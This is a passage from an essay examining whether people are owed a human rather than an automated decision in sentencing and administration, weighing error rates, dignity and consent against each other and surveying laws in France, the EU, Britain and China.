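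Participation looks more promising as a basis for a right to a human decision, because American law lets a defendant represent himself even when a lawyer would do better. But Huq points out that the same constitutional right lets him choose a lawyer to speak for him, as most defendants do. He also doubts that facing a person is always more dignified, since a welfare applicant may have to hear a powerful stranger who dislikes her discuss her failings in public. If some people simply want to talk to a human being, he suspects that their children won't feel the same need.

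Taking part can also correct mistakes, as it did for Catherine Taylor, whom the automated background check had flagged in error. Huq replies that reviewers make new mistakes. If Taylor can appeal, so can applicants whom the machine refused correctly, and he expects reviewers to believe some of them, which may leave a needier family without a home. Wealth and education will affect who appeals. Where the law lists exactly which facts count, an applicant's other reasons can't change the result. Huq would rather spend the money for human review on testing and improving the automated system.

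This conclusion about Taylor is too hasty. Much of the evidence concerns officials who adjusted predictions about whether someone would reoffend, a task people do badly. Checking whether a criminal record belongs to the right person is a different task, and a careful clerk can do it well. A government could also test its software and hear appeals. But the appeals would be there to correct mistakes, so a second machine that corrected more of them than a person would could hear the appeals just as well.

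Perhaps the state owes people a certain kind of decision, such as one with reasons, whatever the result. Huq replies that officials often give no reasons. Trial judges overrule objections without explanation, and the US Supreme Court rejects most appeals the same way. That shows there is no general duty to explain, but a court might still owe an explanation for a prison sentence.

The state might also owe people an individual decision. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing at that moment. If the screen turns out to have been red, the owner was merely unlucky, but something may be wrong with the friend's eyesight.

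Huq accepts that this matters when a court punishes someone for a past act, since a punishment based on statistics doesn't deter. But he thinks deterrence is the state's concern, not the defendant's. He seems wrong about that, because if courts convicted people for what others like them usually do, nobody could stay out of prison by obeying the law. Defendants can therefore insist on evidence that depends on what they did. But this doesn't give them a right to a human decision, since, as Huq says, a machine can use such evidence and a human can ignore it.

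Human decisions may also be good for the whole system. Because they are slow and expensive, they can restrain a government that would otherwise coerce more people. Judges also develop the law as they apply it, and machines may strengthen the governments and companies that already hold the most data. Huq sympathises with these concerns but doubts that individuals could do much about them by each asking for a human decision. Auditing the software or breaking up concentrations of power would be more direct. A country might be wise to keep human judges so that the law keeps developing, even if it doesn't owe one to any particular defendant.

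### The right to a better machine

Huq would give Taylor a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one. At a minimum, the system couldn't rely on flawed training data and would have to meet common industry standards of performance. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly. If a calibrated system gives a group of people a 30 per cent risk of reoffending, about 30 per cent of them reoffend. Huq presents his wider version as tentative, and it lets the industry decide how demanding the performance standards are.

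Huq thinks governments shouldn't use machines to make decisions where nothing measurable can stand in for what matters, as may be true of good teaching, or where the decision requires a moral judgment. The second limit probably covers the woman's sentence, since the choice between three years and four depends partly on how much blame she deserves. But he bases this limit on what machines can do rather than on what she is owed. If a later system made such judgments well, the right he defends would give her no reason to object to it.

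Huq also avoids arguing from dignity, which he considers too vague to be useful without a fuller theory. Tasioulas and Susienka have since offered such theories, about answerability and recognition respect, and Huq's four replies don't refute them.

### The case for a right

Neither of them thinks this settles the matter. Tasioulas accepts that faster and more consistent decisions can outweigh the values he defends. He doesn't expect a single verdict for or against AI judges, and would weigh each proposal separately, considering the area of law, the values at stake and the money available. A country with a huge backlog of small debt claims might reasonably automate those decisions and keep human judges for criminal cases.

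Susienka claims a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She names Huq as an advocate of such a right, although his article argues against it. The cases she has in mind probably concern people's liberty, health and relationships, and she wants public debate to settle which ones qualify. She accepts that AI may sometimes be better than a long delay, but warns that each such use weakens the incentive to hire and train people. A right can have exceptions, as the right to free speech does when courts punish perjury.

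The international lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a human right. It would then be universal and inalienable, and states would have to protect people from companies as well as from officials. Versions of it appear in French law from 1978, European law from 1995, Chinese law from 2021 and an African Union treaty that took effect in 2023. Shany observes that lawmakers justify it in much the same way as other human rights, by appealing to dignity, participation and the danger of arbitrary power.

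Agreement among so many governments is some evidence that the right addresses a real concern. But Shany acknowledges that the laws define the right differently. Some ban certain automated decisions, some let people opt out, and others only let them appeal. Several of the justifications he lists, such as the risk of discrimination, would also no longer apply if the machines improved. So governments may agree that people need a safeguard against bad machines without agreeing that anyone is owed a human decision even when a machine would decide well.

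### What three mistakes in a hundred are worth

An invented example shows how much a human decision would have to be worth. Suppose officials decide 12 per cent of cases wrongly and a machine decides 9 per cent wrongly. Let L be the loss to a person from a wrong decision, and let w be the worth to each person of having a human decide. Leaving aside cost and delay, the human is preferable only if

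w > 0.12L − 0.09L = 0.03L

Among 1,000 people, the officials make 120 mistakes and the machine makes 90. If the officials decide, everyone gets the benefit of a human decision, but 30 more of the decisions are wrong. If a wrong decision means an extra year in prison, the average added loss per person, 0.03L, is about eleven days. The woman could ask herself whether she would serve eleven more days to have a judge decide.

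Many people might say yes. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued a human's involvement about as much as a 20-percentage-point fall in the rate of wrongful rejections. If we take that literally, w is about 0.2L, nearly seven times what the example requires. But they may have valued a human's involvement partly because they expected fewer mistakes, and they weren't facing prison.

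The formula has an awkward result for people who want humans to decide mainly when the stakes are high. The value that a human decision must have rises with L. If w stayed the same, humans should decide parking fines and machines should decide prison terms. Defenders of human judges therefore need w to grow at least as fast as L. Susienka could say that it does, because the moral weight of a decision increases with its effect on someone's life, but she would have to defend this further claim.

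If human and machine error rates are equal, any positive w is enough to favor the human decision. The matched cases can therefore show whether a human decision has value of its own, but not how much. Other disadvantages of a human decision can still outweigh that value, as when a defendant has to wait a year in jail for a judge.

The totals also don't distinguish between kinds of mistake. Suppose the officials are too harsh in 2 per cent of cases and too lenient in 10 per cent, while the machine is too harsh in 6 per cent and too lenient in 3 per cent. The machine makes fewer mistakes overall, but it is three times as likely to wrong a defendant by punishing her too harshly. She would have reason to choose the official even if w were zero.

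Mistakes can also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are immigrants, and the officials are wrong about 12 per cent of immigrants and of everyone else. The machine makes 50 of its 90 mistakes about immigrants:

| | Officials' mistakes | Machine's mistakes | The human is preferable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 immigrants | 24 (12%) | 50 (25%) | w is zero or more |
| 800 others | 96 (12%) | 40 (5%) | w is more than 0.07L |
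| All 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 90 (9%) | w is more than 0.03L |

An immigrant could fairly object that the machine, though better on average, treats people like her worse. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes how this can happen. If police watch an immigrant neighbourhood more closely, they record more crime there, and a system that learns from their records will send police back to that neighbourhood. In the 1980s a British medical school used a program that had learned from its earlier admissions decisions, and the program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds.

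Going back to human decisions wouldn't have helped those applicants, because the program had copied the staff's decisions. Huq adds that a government can correct software centrally, which is harder to do with thousands of officials. But it usually can't make a risk score fair by every measure at once. When groups reoffend at different rates, equalising one measure of false alarms between them tends to make another unequal. Someone has to decide which inequality matters most, which is the kind of moral judgment Huq would keep from machines.

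### Respect as a constraint

All of this treats respect as something that enough accuracy can outweigh, which isn't how people usually think of it. A surgeon may not operate on a patient against his will, even if surgeons choose better than patients in 3 per cent more cases. If the woman's claim to a judge is like the patient's right to refuse surgery, the formula doesn't apply, and the court must give her a judge even though this means 30 more wrong decisions in every thousand.

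The comparison isn't exact, because a patient who refuses an operation chooses the risk himself. Constraints of this kind also usually forbid sacrificing one person to benefit others, but the harm from a ban on automated sentencing would fall on defendants, the people it is supposed to protect. None of them knows beforehand who will get a wrong sentence, and many might prefer the machine.

Few people would insist on a human decision regardless of the error rates. If the machine's error rate fell to 0.1 per cent while the officials' stayed at 12 per cent, keeping the officials would mean 119 more wrong decisions per thousand. Someone who would accept the machine in that case treats respect as a constraint with a threshold, and has to say roughly where the threshold lies.

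### Measured error rates

Most real comparisons concern predictions, because researchers can check later whether the predictions came true. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whom Huq cites, estimated that using an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without more people missing court. Huq also cites a study of domestic violence cases in which about 20 per cent of the defendants whom judges released offended again. The researchers estimated that using an algorithm could have halved that rate.

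Both results are estimates, since nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done if a judge had released them. A judge may also have had other aims, such as letting a mother go home to her children. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Wisconsin that showed judges a risk score in only some bail cases. The scores didn't clearly improve the judges' accuracy, and following the tool alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges. The tool was a simple points system, so a better one might have done better than the judges.

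Real error rates can also be much higher than 9 or 12 per cent. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, the software behind the risk score in the Loomis case, predicted reoffending correctly about 65 per cent of the time. Untrained people recruited online, given a few facts about each defendant, did almost as well. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that people did worse without feedback after each answer, and judges seldom learn whether their predictions were right.

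Huq also draws evidence from American sentencing. One study found that the differences between judges doubled after 2005, when the federal guidelines stopped being binding, and some studies found that racial disparities grew. Huq compares the guidelines to a simple algorithm and thinks that adding human discretion made it worse. The growth in racial disparities is troubling, but differences between judges aren't necessarily mistakes, because some judges may have been correcting sentences that were too rigid.

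Nobody can measure an error rate for the woman's sentence in the same way, because no later event will show whether four years was right. Researchers could compare the system with a panel of judges, but if agreement with the judges is the standard, the system can never do better than they do. Researchers could also test it on narrower legal questions, as Posner and Saran did with GPT-5. Claims that a machine sentences more accurately than people therefore depend on a prior view about which sentences are right.

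### Choosing a judge or waiving one

If people differ in how much they value a human decision, a court could let them choose. In the first example, everyone whose own w was above 0.03L would ask for a human and the rest would take the machine, so nobody would have to set a single w for everyone.

People can normally give up a right that exists for their own benefit. Susienka is willing to let people choose an AI judge. This fits her claim that the defendant is owed recognition, but it fits less well with her claim that handing over such decisions diminishes judges and citizens. If the community also has an interest in who decides, the defendant's consent isn't enough. In American federal courts, for example, a defendant who wants to be tried by a judge without a jury needs the agreement of the prosecutor and the court.

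People can waive a right on one occasion without losing it, so a waivable right is compatible with Shany's idea that human rights are inalienable. A defendant who does without a lawyer at one trial, for example, can still have one at the next.

Using the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is a cautious version of such a choice. Both sides must agree to use it, but they are typically businesses, and neither has the power to imprison the other. A human arbitrator also makes the final decision. So the service shows that some people will accept AI in return for a quicker decision, but it doesn't show that they would do without a person altogether.

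A defendant's choice could be much less free. If the machine can sentence her tomorrow and the judge can't see her for eight months, she may choose the machine only to get out of a crowded jail. Companies could also bury the waiver in a contract that customers have to sign, as many already do with arbitration. For the choice to be fair, a human decision couldn't take much longer or cost more, and nobody could treat a defendant's request for a judge as a sign that she had something to hide.

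The timing of her choice also matters. If she can see the machine's sentence before asking for a judge, she gets two chances at a light one, and so does everyone the machine sentenced correctly. A court could avoid this by making her choose beforehand, but it would then need to offer a separate appeal to correct the machine's mistakes.

### What the law requires

French law has limited automated judgment since 1978, when it forbade courts to base a ruling about someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. The ban made no exception for people who consented, which comes close to the idea that such a judgment is disrespectful in itself, even if the profile is accurate.

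The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is more flexible. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a purely automated decision, but allows one if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, she can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. These are mainly rights to a fair procedure. The contract exception suggests that the law does not treat every purely automated decision as an insult.

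The regulation doesn't cover criminal sentencing. A separate EU directive on policing and criminal justice allows automated decisions if they are authorised by a statute with safeguards that include a right to human intervention. In an EU country, the woman could probably have asked for a person to review her four-year sentence, unless national law ruled out automated sentencing altogether.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This protects answerability, because otherwise SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score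 on the grounds that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't have explained it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies and officials may automate a decision, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new wording would also make clear that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. In early 2026 the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council, and the old wording stands unless both approve a change. The proposal treats human involvement as a safeguard and gives it little value of its own.

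Britain has already gone further in this direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions, as long as the person affected learns about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter rules remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone shouldn't exempt a decision from the rules. This is close to the view that people are owed a good outcome and a fair procedure, with a human available to put things right.

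The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, and its rules for such systems will require human oversight once they apply. The preamble, which isn't binding in itself, adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". It doesn't make this requirement depend on how accurate the machines are. It also mentions judicial independence, which suggests a concern with who holds the court's authority as well as with mistakes.

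Some courts have made their own rules. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their names, which puts Tasioulas's idea of answerability into practice. Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023 not to use automated decision-making in its judgments without first consulting the public, which fits the view that a community has a say in who judges on its behalf. China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may not replace judges however far the technology develops. This is the clearest example of a constraint that no gain in accuracy could lift, though its purpose may be as much to keep officials in control of the courts as to respect defendants.
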